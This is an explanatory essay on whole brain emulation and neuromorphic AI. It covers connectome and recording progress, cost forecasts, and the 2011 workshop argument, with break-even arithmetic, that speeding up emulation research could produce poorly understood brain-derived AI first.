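# Neuromorphic AI as a byproduct of brain emulation research, and why it matters for safety

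## Brain emulation, neuromorphic AI and analytic AI

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for copying a particular brain into software closely enough that the software behaves as that brain would. Neuromorphic AI gets much of its ability from structures or algorithms copied from brains, but it does not copy any one mind. Both draw on much of the same research. Since 2011, some writers on AI risk have argued that work toward emulation would produce neuromorphic AI first, that its makers would barely understand it, and that it would be more dangerous than AI designed from principles its makers could explain. How far this argument holds depends on facts about brains and laboratories, and on how one defines copying a brain and understanding the copy.

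### Scan, translate, run

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute that grew out of a workshop the year before, sets out the technical case for emulation and divides the work into three steps. First, technicians fix the brain chemically, cut it into very thin slices and image each slice through a microscope. This destroys the brain, but Sandberg and Bostrom judged that scanning a living one would be hard. Second, software turns the images into a model by tracing every nerve cell (neuron) from slice to slice, finding the synapses where one neuron passes signals to another, sorting the cells into types and estimating numbers such as the strength of each synapse. Third, a computer runs the model, along with a simulated body and surroundings for it to act in.

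The term "emulation" comes from computer science. Sandberg and Bostrom describe a system whose state x(t) changes by some rule f under inputs I, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and which produces outputs O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system simulates the first if it gives the same outputs, within some tolerance, from a similar starting state and the same inputs. It emulates the first only if it also has the same internal rule f, allowing for a relabelling of states. No brain model could strictly meet this standard, because even three connected neurons can form a chaotic system, in which tiny errors grow until the copy and the original diverge. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest requiring only that the model's errors stay below the brain's own noise, so that whatever the copy does is something the original might have done.

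None of the three steps requires a theory of how brains think. Sandberg and Bostrom explicitly assume that one must know the parts and the local rules by which they interact, but not how these produce the behaviour of the whole. If synchronised oscillations turned out to matter for binding features into a single concept, for example, a correct model of the neurons would generate the oscillations even if nobody had noticed them. Sandberg and Bostrom acknowledge that a team needs some functional understanding to decide which data matter and to test whether the model works. But they also think it entirely possible to learn every part and every interaction and still gain no insight into how these give rise to intelligence, and the worry about neuromorphic AI starts from this possibility.

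How small the parts must be is an open question. The roadmap lists eleven levels of detail, from coarse to fine:

| Level | What the model represents |
|---|---|
| 1 | Modules that process high-level information, as in classic AI |
| 2 | Brain regions and the connections between them |
| 3 | Populations of neurons, by their average activity |
| 4 | Neurons that fire, and the changing state of their synapses |
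| 5 | Also the electrical state of cell membranes, including ion channels |
| 6 | Also concentrations of neurotransmitters and metabolites |
| 7 | Also concentrations of proteins, and gene expression |
| 8 | Also the states of protein complexes |
| 9 | Also the position of those complexes inside the cell |
| 10 | Also the random behaviour of single molecules |
| 11 | Quantum interactions in and between molecules |

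The workshop's consensus was that levels 4 to 6 would be enough. This is weak evidence because it comes from an informal poll of just over a dozen people, two of whom hoped a coarser level would work and two of whom thought levels 8 or 9 might be necessary, at least at first.

Along this scale, emulations that need less computing power require more understanding of the brain. Simulating molecules relies on well-understood physics but would take enormous computers. Replacing a brain region with a module at level 1 takes little computing power but requires knowing what the region computes. A team short of computing power therefore has a reason to find out what brain regions compute, which someone building AI would also want to know.

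Emulation also requires a level below which the details can be ignored, just as the exact currents in a computer chip can be ignored once its logic is known. Sandberg and Bostrom call this scale separation. If brains lack it, whole brain emulation is infeasible, though they think simulations of particular scales and phenomena might still be possible. Evidence against whole brain emulation is therefore not necessarily evidence against neuromorphic AI.

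Brain emulation can also succeed to different degrees. Sandberg and Bostrom's scale starts with a parts list, a complete scan and a database of one brain. Next comes a model with generic brain activity, such as sleep and waking states, then one with the full behaviour and learning capacity of the species, and then one that resembles a particular individual more than any other. They also discuss partial brain emulation, which reproduces only some of what makes a brain capable, for example by emulating a retina or a circuit in the visual cortex. The term can cover both the software and the knowledge needed to build it. The roadmap counts AI applications of partial results among the benefits of the research.

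### What goes into a brain model

A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them. The first appeared in 1986, after a team in Cambridge had traced the roughly 300 neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans* by hand. Janelia Research Campus' *Male CNS Connectome* now covers the brain and nerve cord of a single male fruit fly, about 166,000 neurons. These maps are useful, but they resemble a circuit diagram without the component values. Electron microscopes show the shapes of cells but very little of their chemistry, which helps determine how strongly a synapse acts and how readily a neuron fires.

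To fill in those values, researchers record living neurons. Electrodes pick up the electrical pulses, or spikes, of up to a few thousand neurons at once. In calcium imaging, researchers genetically alter neurons to glow when active, then film them. This method reaches about a million neurons in a mouse, but it is often too slow to separate one spike from the next. Modellers use some of the recorded data to set a model's parameters and hold back the rest to check its predictions. According to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, recordings alone are often not enough to determine the parameters. Researchers also need to switch chosen neurons on or off and see what changes.

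A neuron model is the set of equations that stands in for a cell. One of the simplest, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, has a single voltage V that rises with input current I and drains back toward a resting value:

τ dV/dt = −(V − V_rest) + RI

Here τ sets how slowly the voltage drains and R how strongly the current moves it. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and V resets. More detailed models track separate ion channels, or divide the cell into compartments that each have a voltage. Schons, the physician who led the survey, estimates in the essay *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026) that even a simple neuron needs 100 to 10,000 parameters.

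A brain learns through plasticity, the lasting changes in its neurons and synapses. Some synapses change within minutes, while a neuron's branches can take days or weeks to remodel. A connectome maps a brain's connections at one moment, and the rules of plasticity cannot be deduced from it. A model without plasticity might respond to its surroundings for a while, but it could not learn anything lasting.

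Researchers have not settled whether a brain model without plasticity counts as an emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues, on the website *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, say a "minimal" emulation needs nearly all the neurons, an accurate connectome, a diversity of cell types, at least a simple spiking model of each neuron, and time resolution as fine as the spikes. They do not require plasticity. For a biologically faithful emulation, Schons, in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (2025), also requires the growth and pruning of connections, interacting chemical signals that modulate the neurons, and a virtual body. This higher standard seems right for emulating a person, because a copy that could not form new memories would soon stop behaving as the original would.

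### What a human emulation still lacks

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, and probably no more than 5,000 even counting those in overlapping parts of neuroscience, hardware and software.

The largest piece of human brain that anyone has imaged in enough detail to map its connections is about one cubic millimetre of temporal cortex, or 0.00007% of the whole brain. Imaging it produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Software found about 16,000 cells in it, and the original release included 104 cells that human proofreaders had corrected.

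A mouse has about 70 million neurons and a human 86 billion, so a mouse connectome is the usual step towards a human one. In 2023 Wellcome's *Scaling connectomics* set out a plan for a complete mouse map. By Schons's account, it estimated $200–300 million for imaging, another $7–21 billion for human proofreading, and up to 17 years of work. Schons now thinks about five years and $100 million could be enough, although later in the same essay the estimate for the first mouse connectome is in the low hundreds of millions. The saving would come from a gel that swells tissue until ordinary light microscopes can resolve its synapses, protein tags that give each neuron its own colour code, and a Google program that cuts human proofreading by a factor of about 80. Researchers have tried these methods only on small volumes, not on a whole mouse brain, so the new figures are forecasts. Schons multiplies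 by a thousand to get roughly $100 billion for a first human connectome at current equipment prices.

Recording lags further behind, and money alone may not fix it. Nobody has recorded even 90% of the neurons in any organism's brain at single-neuron resolution. The best efforts reach around 80% in larval zebrafish, half in the roundworm and one or two percent in the mouse. In people, surgeons have used a probe during brain surgery to record about 100 neurons at once, typically for ten to twenty minutes. Zanichelli and colleagues see no current or easily foreseeable technology that could record every neuron in a mouse, because light scatters in tissue and cellular detail is lost deeper than about a millimetre.

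The hope of emulating large brains therefore depends on a structure-to-function model, which predicts how a neuron or synapse behaves from its shape and molecules. With a good model, researchers could infer from dead tissue much of what they cannot record in a living brain. They would have to develop it in small animals, where they can measure both structure and function, and then trust it to hold in mammals. The problem is unsolved, and Schons calls the approach speculative and surprisingly underexplored.

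Computing power is a lesser obstacle than data. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai ran a simplified model with 86 billion neurons on about 14,000 graphics processors. It ran at 1/120 of real speed and covered about five minutes of simulated time. They extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain and gave each neuron an average of about 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth of the real number. The run is good evidence that computers can simulate a network of that size, but weak evidence about human brains. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance*, a short summary of the survey, names the need for "more and higher quality experimental data" as the main barrier.

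The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* (2026) reports an estimate of three to eight years for zebrafish and fruit fly emulations and a few decades for a human one. Schons guesses that the first human emulation will arrive by the late 2040s and cost tens of billions of dollars, with error bars extending to ten times the cost and 20 to 50 more years. The guessed cost is less than the extrapolated price of the connectome alone, so Schons presumably expects costs to fall further. Schons expects AI to speed up parts of the work a great deal, but doubts that these gains will compound across a long chain of steps that depend on tissue chemistry.

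Schons expects the first emulations to model a generic human brain rather than any particular person's, because researchers will have to pool data from many animals or people.

### Copying and understanding

The entry for neuromorphic AI on LessWrong, an online forum where many writers on AI risk publish, describes it as AI with most of its functionality copied from the human brain. It adds that the creators need not understand the inner workings any further than is necessary to simulate them. This definition combines how much of a system's ability its makers copied from a brain with how well they understand the way it works, though the two can vary independently.

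Systems copy the brain to different degrees. A rough test of whether a system is neuromorphic is to imagine replacing whatever came from the brain with something ordinary. If the system would lose most of its ability, it is neuromorphic. Its makers may have copied a structure, such as a wiring pattern, or an algorithm they had worked out from experiments, and the brain doesn't have to be human.

For this purpose, the makers of a system understand it when they can explain why it works and predict what it will do in new circumstances or after a change to one part. Knowing the parts is not enough, because an emulation team might know every synapse and update rule and still have no idea why the network prefers one action to another.

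Researchers sometimes understand the brain circuits they copy. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a model of about 3,000 neurons that a team built from the wiring of a larval zebrafish's brainstem. Researchers already knew that this circuit turns signals about eye velocity into a stable eye position. The model correctly predicted how sensitive each population of neurons is to eye position. An AI component built that way would be neuromorphic and fairly transparent. The argument about danger concerns only systems whose builders copy a great deal from the brain and understand little of what they copy.

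| Kind of system | Copied from a brain | Understood by its makers |
|---|---|---|
| Whole brain emulation | Everything that matters, from one particular brain | The parts and their interactions; the whole perhaps hardly at all |
| Neuromorphic AI | Much of its ability, but no one mind | Anywhere from well to barely |
| Analytic AI | Usually little or nothing | Well enough to explain why it works |
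| Trained AI | Usually no more than loose inspiration | Only in part |

Analytic AI is AI whose makers designed it from principles and can explain why it works. A simple example is a route planner that finds the shortest path by a known algorithm. Bostrom calls this kind of AI "synthetic" and other writers call it "de novo", but both terms also cover trained AI, which gets its abilities from optimisation on data. A program adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the outputs improve, and the engineers who wrote the program only partly understand the result. Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, are trained AI. Comparisons of neuromorphic AI with "ordinary" AI need to specify whether "ordinary" means analytic or trained, because language models are not transparent either.

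The categories overlap in some cases. If neuroscientists worked out an algorithm of the cortex so completely that engineers could derive it from first principles, a program built on it would be both neuromorphic, because the algorithm came from the brain, and analytic, because engineers understood how it worked.

Neuromorphic hardware consists of chips built to work somewhat like neurons. Sandberg and Bostrom discuss such dedicated chips as a possibly more efficient way to run an emulation. Despite its name, the hardware belongs to neither scheme, because the choice of chip doesn't determine how much of the software came from a brain or how well anyone understands it.

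### Hard cases

A hand-written program, such as a controller for a factory valve, is analytic AI even when it runs on a brain-like chip. The chip imitates neurons, but the program's ability comes from the engineer who wrote it and can explain every line. Conversely, the Fudan model imitated a brain on ordinary graphics processors.

An image network loosely inspired by the visual cortex is a little harder to classify. Many such networks pass a picture through layers of small filters that each process one patch, an arrangement based partly on what neuroscientists found in the cortex decades ago. The designers borrowed the idea but not the details, and the filters themselves came from training. Transformers don't use this arrangement, yet they perform about as well on images when they have enough data. By the removal test, little of the network's ability depends on the brain, so it is trained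 AI. In *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a summary of part of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, Katja Grace (2014) makes the related point that an AI copying only a few key insights about brains might turn out very unlike a human.

Now suppose that the network has one unit for each neuron in a fly's visual system and the same connections between them, while training sets the values that the connectome leaves out, such as the strength of each synapse. Both labels apply. One can test whether the network's ability to detect motion comes from the copied wiring or the trained values by giving the same training to a network with scrambled wiring. If the scrambled network does much worse, the fly's wiring contributes to the ability and the system is neuromorphic. If it does equally well, the ability doesn't depend on the resemblance to the fly. How well the makers understand the network is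 a separate question, and the answer may differ from one part of the network to another.

It is unclear how to classify a distorted copy of a person. Imagine that a team scans someone's brain, and the resulting software has most of the person's skills but not quite their character. In Grace's summary, a low-fidelity upload might be humanlike without being any specific human, or might do some human tasks while being alien in other respects. A slightly damaged copy is a poor whole brain emulation, but one so damaged that it has a brain's abilities without any particular person's mind is better called neuromorphic AI. No one can say where the line falls, and checking would be difficult. For animals, Sandberg and Bostrom propose training the animal before the scan and seeing whether the copy still gives the trained response. That tests a memory or a skill, but it would not reveal that a person's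 copy had lost, for instance, some of its concern for other people. The scan would also have destroyed the original, so the copy could not be compared with it.

A generic human emulation of the sort Schons expects is also hard to classify, because it would copy nearly everything about a human brain but no particular person's mind. Under a strict reading of the definition, that makes it neuromorphic AI. But if the model were good, it might have normal human feelings and motives, and LessWrong ranks neuromorphic AI as less safe than whole brain emulation because it lacks a high-quality replica of human values. For safety purposes, such a model would therefore be closer to an emulation, provided the pooled data produced a working human mind.

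A language model that imitates a person is a clearer case, at least today. Zanichelli and colleagues consider one trained on somebody's diary. It might reproduce the writer's style and opinions convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory the diary never mentions, it would most likely invent something plausible. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. The diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. This seems decisive for private memories but less so for ordinary human reactions, which a large model has learned a great deal about from other people's writing. In either case, the developers copied only what a brain produced, so the system is trained AI.

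Some definitions give a different answer. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines a whole brain emulation as a program that behaves "truly as a human", even over long timescales, without mentioning how the program came about. Taken literally, this would include a language model that never failed to imitate a human. Under Sandberg and Bostrom's definition, that model would still be a simulation, because the right behaviour would have come about in some other way.

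Models trained on brain activity instead of text are the hardest to classify. One team trained a deep network on 900 minutes of recordings from about 67,000 neurons in the visual cortex of mice watching films, so that it predicted how each neuron would respond to new films. Although the team did not copy the brain's wiring, the network's units developed the same preferences for orientation and position as the real neurons. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports a similar but far larger plan, a model of the human brain trained on data that scientists intend to collect over five years. A network trained this way could learn the brain's own algorithms, which would make it neuromorphic even though nobody set out to copy them. It could also learn a different way to make the same predictions. The two kinds of network would behave alike until they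 met a situation unlike anything in the recordings.

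## The argument against speeding up brain emulation

The writers who first argued against speeding up brain emulation worried that a push for it might produce neuromorphic AI along the way. They did not object to emulation itself, and most of them thought it would be a safer way to reach advanced AI than the alternatives.

### Emulation as the safer route

*Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?* (Salamon, 2011) reports an informal poll at a workshop during the 2009 Singularity Summit, a yearly conference on the future of AI. The vast majority of participants thought emulation would be a safer route to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. Because the poll was informal and Salamon gives no numbers, it is weak evidence even of what specialists believed. The poll was also only about whether emulation would be safer, and someone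 could think so without wanting to speed it up.

Anna Salamon and Carl Shulman were colleagues at the Singularity Institute, an AI risk research group that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They tried to work out why emulation might be safer and whether anyone could make it come first. Salamon gave a talk on this work at a 2011 conference on AGI, and MIRI (2014) released a transcript.

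In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, Salamon started from the premise that a world with emulations would not stay as it was. If human researchers can design AGI, emulated researchers can design it faster, so such a world either develops AGI or somehow stops the research for good. The important question is whether going through emulation first improves the odds that the later stages go well, and Salamon thought it probably did.

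One reason concerned races between projects. Suppose one project is four years ahead of its nearest rival, as Salamon said the United States was with the atomic bomb. If the leader reaches emulation first and can run its emulations at a thousand times human speed, its four-year lead gives it 4,000 years of working time to design safety measures. This requires a lot of computing power, and it helps only if the leader keeps its lead and uses the time to work on safety.

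Salamon's other reasons rest on how much people already know about people. A project could choose carefully whom to emulate and design institutions for emulations before any existed. It could also test the same emulation repeatedly from a saved starting point. Fast emulations would experience ordinary computers as slow, so they could more easily monitor the AI programs they were experimenting with. They would also do more thinking per unit of computing power, so they might rely on theory where human researchers would rely on brute force.

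Salamon then considered whether efforts to speed up emulation could work. Emulation needs computer hardware, brain imaging, and enough computational neuroscience to interpret the images. Salamon thought that hardware would be hard to influence and that neuroscience was the most likely bottleneck, so extra research funding might help there. "But all three of these inputs also speed up brain-like AI," Salamon added, leaving open whether emulation or brain-like AI would gain more. Salamon concluded only that accelerating brain research was worth investigating.

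Others had already raised the same doubt, including Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind. They suggested that the scanning and neuroscience needed for emulation might make powerful AI possible well before emulation itself. In that case, faster scanning would mainly bring AI sooner, and more of that AI would follow the brain's design.

### The 2011 workshop

After the 2011 Singularity Summit, a group considered at a two-day workshop whether humanity should accelerate the technologies behind emulation. According to the Singularity Institute's report on the workshop, the group's "collective best guess" was that humanity should not.

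The report describes the method as an expert elicitation, which gathers specialists' judgments when data are lacking, and notes that its design had many shortcomings. The participants had no similar past event to check their guesses against. Their numbers are best read as a record of what one group believed in 2011.

The group put the chance of a "win" at roughly 14% if de novo AI came first, whether or not its makers had designed it to be friendly to humans. De novo AI here includes both trained and analytic AI. Some readers of the report found 14% too optimistic, and one wondered whether it included partial wins, such as a universe filled only with simple pleasure.

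Later accounts of the workshop also give an 85% chance that neuromorphic AI would come before whole brain emulation. This figure may be conditional on a deliberate push for emulation, or it may be an estimate for the ordinary course of events, in which case a push could raise or lower it. The calculation below treats 85% as the chance given a push, and also assumes that the push succeeds in producing either neuromorphic AI or emulation before de novo AI.

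The argument left open the possibility that some topics within emulation research were still worth accelerating, as a member of the Institute's staff agreed when a reader asked.

### Bostrom's technology coupling

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) put the argument in more general terms. Bostrom uses the term "technology coupling" for cases where developing one technology tends to bring about another. Anyone who wants to promote the first must then judge the two together. If emulation is coupled with neuromorphic AI, working toward emulation could be bad even if emulation itself would be good.

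Bostrom was also less sure than the 2009 participants that emulation would be good. According to *Superintelligence 27*, an online reading group's summary of the relevant part of the book, Bostrom considered three supposed advantages and found a difficulty with each. People understand human behavior but know less about how modified emulations would behave. Emulations might inherit human values, but this could require a more exact copy than useful work would, and humans are often not very nice. A transition through emulation might be slower, which would give people more time to react but also make power more likely to end up divided among many competitors, which Bostrom considered bad.

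On balance, Bostrom thought emulation would probably reduce the risk of the first transition to machine intelligence. He was unsure whether it would reduce the total risk, because a second transition, from emulations to AI, might follow.

### The premises

The argument can be set out as follows:

1. A push for whole brain emulation would give people the means to build neuromorphic AI before anyone completed a whole emulation.
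2. Someone would use those means.
3. Neuromorphic AI would be more dangerous than the AI that would otherwise have come first.
4. The chance of reaching emulation first, and the benefit of doing so, would not make up for this.

If all four are true, pushing for emulation makes a good outcome less likely.

Premise 1 holds only if partial knowledge of the brain is useful for AI. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* makes a very strong version of this claim, arguing that solving nearly all the problems of emulation would be great but solving anywhere between 5% and 95% of them would be quite bad. Premise 2 also depends on what AI developers choose to do, because they might have the brain's methods available and ignore them if their own methods work better.

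Premise 3 requires neuromorphic AI to be worse than the kind of AI that would actually be built instead. Showing that neuromorphic AI would be dangerous isn't enough, since the workshop's participants thought de novo AI would probably end badly too. The premise looks fairly plausible if the alternative is analytic AI, but less secure if it is trained AI, which is not transparent either.

Premise 4 depends on how large the differences are. Someone could accept the first three premises and still favour speeding up emulation because they think it would be so much safer that even a small chance of it is worth the risk.

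### Earlier arrival

The workshop's report names timing as the most important tiebreaker. Pushing on emulation would, if anything, bring machine superintelligence sooner, and the group thought this would, other things being equal, lower the chance of a win. Calling timing a tiebreaker suggests that the participants did not think the danger of neuromorphic AI was enough to decide the matter by itself.

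The timing argument does not depend on premise 3. Even if neuromorphic AI were just as safe as de novo AI, bringing it forward by ten years would leave ten fewer years for safety research and for governments to prepare. The same reasoning applies to speeding up de novo AI. When a reader of the report asked about this, the Institute's staff member agreed and said the Institute already recommended against accelerating de novo AI.

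The argument holds only if speeding up brain emulation research would change when the first superintelligence arrives. If trained AI reaches superintelligence well before anyone has learned enough from brains to build it, faster brain research won't change the date unless its findings help the developers of trained AI.

It also assumes that waiting is fairly safe. In *Superintelligence 27*, Kenzi Amodei questions a similar assumption in Bostrom's case against faster computer hardware. Nobody has seen signs of alien civilisations, although there are at least 10^22 stars, so something must usually stop life from spreading visibly through space. If that barrier lies in humanity's future, it is probably not a superintelligence that takes over its surroundings, because that would be as visible from afar as the civilisation that built it. Other dangers, some of which could strike before AI arrives,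 would then deserve more weight, and delay would be riskier. This is only a weak reason to doubt the tiebreaker, because the barrier may lie far in the past, for example at the origin of life, in which case the absence of visible aliens is little evidence about the risks of waiting.

### The break-even point

The workshop's figures make it possible to work out how good emulation would have to be for a push to pay off. Let e be the chance of a good outcome if emulation comes first, and n the chance if neuromorphic AI comes first. With a push, emulation comes first 15% of the time and neuromorphic AI 85% of the time. Without one, de novo AI comes first and the chance of a good outcome is 14%. The push therefore helps only if

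0.15e + 0.85n > 0.14

If n is 0.05, so that neuromorphic AI turns out well about a third as often as de novo AI, then e must exceed 0.65. If n is 0.10, e must exceed about 0.37, and if n is 0.14, e need only exceed 0.14. These values of n are illustrations, not estimates by the workshop.

Rearranging the inequality shows why the bar moves so fast:

0.15(e − 0.14) > 0.85(0.14 − n)

The left side is the gain from the push when emulation comes first, and the right side is the loss when neuromorphic AI does. Since 0.85 is nearly six times 0.15, emulation has to be almost six percentage points better than de novo AI to offset each point by which neuromorphic AI is worse.

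The 85% is a guess, so the table shows, for different values, how high e must be for a push to help.

| Chance of a good outcome after neuromorphic AI (n, illustrative) | If neuromorphic AI comes first 50% of the time | If 85% | If 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.65 | No value of e is high enough |
| 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

In the bottom row, where neuromorphic AI is just as safe as de novo AI, the probability that it comes first doesn't matter. Emulation then only has to be safer than de novo AI, which most of the 2009 participants already believed it was. The argument therefore depends mostly on premise 3. Premises 1 and 2, which together determine how likely neuromorphic AI is to come first, can only multiply the harm that premise 3 describes. If n were 0.17, slightly above the figure for de novo AI, the push would help even if emulation always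 ended in disaster.

The conclusion also depends on the workshop's 14% estimate of the chance that de novo AI turns out well. Suppose neuromorphic AI is four-fifths as likely as de novo AI to turn out well. To justify speeding up emulation, emulation then has to be a little more than twice as likely as de novo AI to turn out well. That threshold is only about 11% for someone who gives de novo AI a 5% chance, but it is over 100% for someone who gives it 50%, so no emulation could be safe enough. On this assumption, readers who thought 14% too optimistic had less reason to accept the workshop's conclusion.

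Bostrom reached a similar conclusion without the arithmetic. According to the reading group's summary, promoting emulation looks better to people who are pessimistic about humans' ability to control AI, who worry less about neuromorphic AI, and who expect emulation and AI to arrive at about the same time. The 80,000 Hours profile *Whole brain emulation* adapts Bostrom's considerations for people choosing careers and concludes that work on emulation could be extremely valuable for someone who is pessimistic about other forms of AI, provided the research makes emulation substantially more likely to come first. That condition is demanding, because if the 85% estimate is right, pushing for emulation usually fails to make it arrive first.

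### What the formula leaves out

A realistic research push might lower the probability that de novo AI comes first by, say, two percentage points. No real programme could lower it from 100% to zero. If those two points are divided between neuromorphic AI and emulation in the same 85:15 ratio, the break-even value of e stays the same, and only the size of the benefit or harm shrinks.

Pushing for emulation could be beneficial on balance if neuromorphic AI might come first even without the push. The push could then help emulation catch up, which is a gain whenever emulation is safer than neuromorphic AI, regardless of how either compares with de novo AI. A project that improved scanning without revealing how the brain computes might have this effect, while one that worked out the algorithms of the cortex might put emulation further behind. The formula treats both as pushes for emulation.

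The calculation also leaves out timing. Suppose, again for illustration, that the earlier arrival caused by a push lowers the chance of a good outcome by a tenth, whichever technology comes first. The condition becomes 0.9(0.15e + 0.85n) > 0.14. With n at 0.10, the value e must exceed rises from about 0.37 to 0.47. With n at 0.14, it rises from 0.14 to 0.24. A modest harm from haste can therefore determine whether the condition holds when the technologies are otherwise about equally safe.

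The figures may also depend on one another. If the brain's main algorithms turn out to be simple, neuromorphic AI is more likely to come first, but its makers are also more likely to understand it. For example, there could be two equally likely cases, one where neuromorphic AI comes first 95% of the time and n is 0.15, and one where it comes first 75% of the time and n is 0.05. The averages are still 85% and 0.10, but if e is the same in both cases, it now has to exceed only 0.33, a small correction in favour of the push.

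The value of e is harder to estimate than the formula suggests, because it has to cover everything that follows emulation, including any later transition to AI, and not just the period in which emulations are the most capable minds. Salamon's 4,000 years of safety work would raise e, but Salamon's talk also mentioned that a group could use the same speed to seize power, which would lower it.

Finally, the formula counts every outcome as either good or bad and leaves out what happens to anyone along the way. Bostrom noted that people alive today might reasonably want advanced technology sooner, since it could save some of them from dying. Emulations might also be conscious, and 80,000 Hours warns that creating them would raise separate problems even if it reduced the risk from AI. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a recent essay on whether emulations could reduce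 risk while AGI and superintelligence are being developed, sets their moral status aside, which keeps the question manageable. But a programme that passed the break-even test could still be wrong if it made thousands of failed or suffering copies.

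## Why partial results would come before a whole emulation

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen makes the fullest case for premise 1, that a push for emulation would make neuromorphic AI possible first, in the 2026 essay *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*. Benson-Tilsen objects to what researchers would have to produce on the way to a human emulation, but thinks a true emulation would be well worth its risks, because a person running as software could increase their own intelligence and might then find a way to protect humanity from AI. Benson-Tilsen is not a neuroscientist and describes the essay's views as recently formed.

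The essay defines emulation research as work that helps people reproduce, in software, the brain structure that produces human intelligence. By this definition, partial success would almost automatically give AI developers something they could use. It takes more argument to show that nobody could finish a human emulation without first doing a great deal of such work. Benson-Tilsen doesn't extend the worry to neuroscience in general, which seems fairly unlikely to produce dangerous partial emulations soon. A project that aims at emulation is different because it has to prioritize the results that make such emulations possible.

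### Uneven progress

Emulating a brain requires many kinds of information, some much harder to get than others. Benson-Tilsen lists ten sources of difficulty, including the size of a species' brain, how easily instruments reach a region, how fast a process unfolds and how rare a cell type is. On this view, attempts to model a single living cell in full may be a better guide to the difficulty than reading a program off a hard drive that is difficult to access.

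Progress so far has been uneven in this way. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of reconstructing one neuron has fallen from $16,500 for the first roundworm connectome to roughly $100 in recent zebrafish projects. But sensors exist for only a small fraction of the hundreds of chemical signals that modulate neurons. The partial maps and recordings that already exist suggest that brain data is very unlikely to arrive all at once. A team could in principle spend 95% of its effort designing and building a scanner before it had any brain data, and then obtain everything, but Benson-Tilsen also considers this very unlikely.

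The argument can be put more exactly. Suppose an emulation needs several components, and researchers solve component i in year T_i. The emulation has to wait for the last of them. An AI that needs only some subset S of the components has to wait only for the last one in S. If developers then need d more years to turn those components into a working AI, neuromorphic AI comes first when

max(T_i for i in S) + d < max(T_i for all i)

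For illustration, let researchers solve wiring in 2035, the fast electrical behaviour of neurons in 2040, plasticity in 2050 and the slower chemistry in 2060. If the first three components are enough for a useful AI and adapting them takes five years, neuromorphic AI arrives in 2055, five years before the emulation. If adapting them takes fifteen years, or if the AI needs the slow chemistry too, the emulation arrives first. (Assembling the emulation would also take time, which helps the premise a little.)

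Benson-Tilsen gives good reasons to expect the dates to be far apart, but offers less on whether a small subset would be useful and how long developers would need to exploit it. Most of the objections concern these two points.

### Why the value stays negative for so long

According to Benson-Tilsen, the value of emulation research falls as the research progresses and becomes positive only when it has almost fully succeeded. An AI developer can benefit from a single well-copied mechanism, so useful abilities would arrive early. The safety benefit would come later because it depends on the copy having humane motives, which it could lack if any of many brain features were missing or distorted. A project that stalled halfway would therefore have produced only the harmful results. Even a successful project would have given others years to use its earlier results.

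Benson-Tilsen further argues that people who hope an emulation could outperform AI assume an emulated person would have some decisive ability that AI systems lack. If so, the project would have to get that ability into a computer at some point, probably well before the emulation was fully human, and others could take it from then on.

This is persuasive if the emulation's advantage is its intelligence. But some of the advantages Salamon described in 2011 are of other kinds, such as being able to choose whom to emulate. If AI systems already matched people in ability and all that was missing was a mind people had reason to trust, progress toward an emulation might add little to what AI can do. However, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* questions whether emulations would obviously be more trustworthy than AI, which is a problem for this reply too.

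### Filling gaps by training

Researchers who cannot measure part of a brain may train the model's missing values until it reproduces recorded activity or behaviour, or just performs a task well. *Modular Brain AUNNs for Uploads*, a proposal on the essayist Gwern's website, extends this approach to every region of a brain, modelling each with a separate neural network. The networks would train together to reproduce both detailed data from their own regions and coarse signals from the whole brain, such as electrical activity recorded at the scalp (EEG).

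Benson-Tilsen objects that such training increases a model's ability faster than its likeness to a human. Many settings of the missing numbers might make a model perform well, but only a few would match the brain, and rewarding performance does not favor those few. It is also much easier to measure whether a model has solved a problem than whether it solved it as a person would. Training a model to imitate people helps somewhat, but language models already imitate people fairly well without working like people internally. Each round of training could therefore produce a system that was more capable but, on average, less human, and AI developers would learn from it how to do the same.

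How serious this objection is depends on the data. If researchers can record most of an animal's neurons and check the model by switching chosen cells on and off, they will rule out more wrong settings, and training can improve both the model's ability and its likeness to the animal's brain. That may be achievable in small animals. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that single-cell recordings across the human brain will probably never be available, so the objection is strongest for the human brain, which matters most here.

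They would rather rely on a structure-to-function model. Their main example is an experiment in mouse cortex which found that a synapse's size reliably predicts its strength. Benson-Tilsen replies that even if this worked for every electrical property, it would leave out the slower changes in gene activity and cell shape that learning depends on. The brain model's largest gap would therefore be in the part that lets it acquire new abilities.

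### The thirty-second human

Benson-Tilsen describes, as one example, a copy that behaves just like a person for about thirty seconds and then drifts. During that time, the copy relies mostly on connections it already has. To go on thinking for a day, it has to learn. Its makers couldn't measure how human neurons learn, so they trained a substitute that learns about as well. The substitute shapes every new memory and habit, so the longer the copy runs, the more of its mind comes from an inhuman learning process, though it may remain highly intelligent.

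A project could avoid creating a learning algorithm by copying only the fast electrical behaviour of neurons. Some people have suggested this would be safer because they think the brain's dangerous algorithms lie in its slower chemistry. Benson-Tilsen replies that a copy that couldn't learn would hardly be worth having, since an emulation that could think like a human for only a minute would be about as useful as a modern language model.

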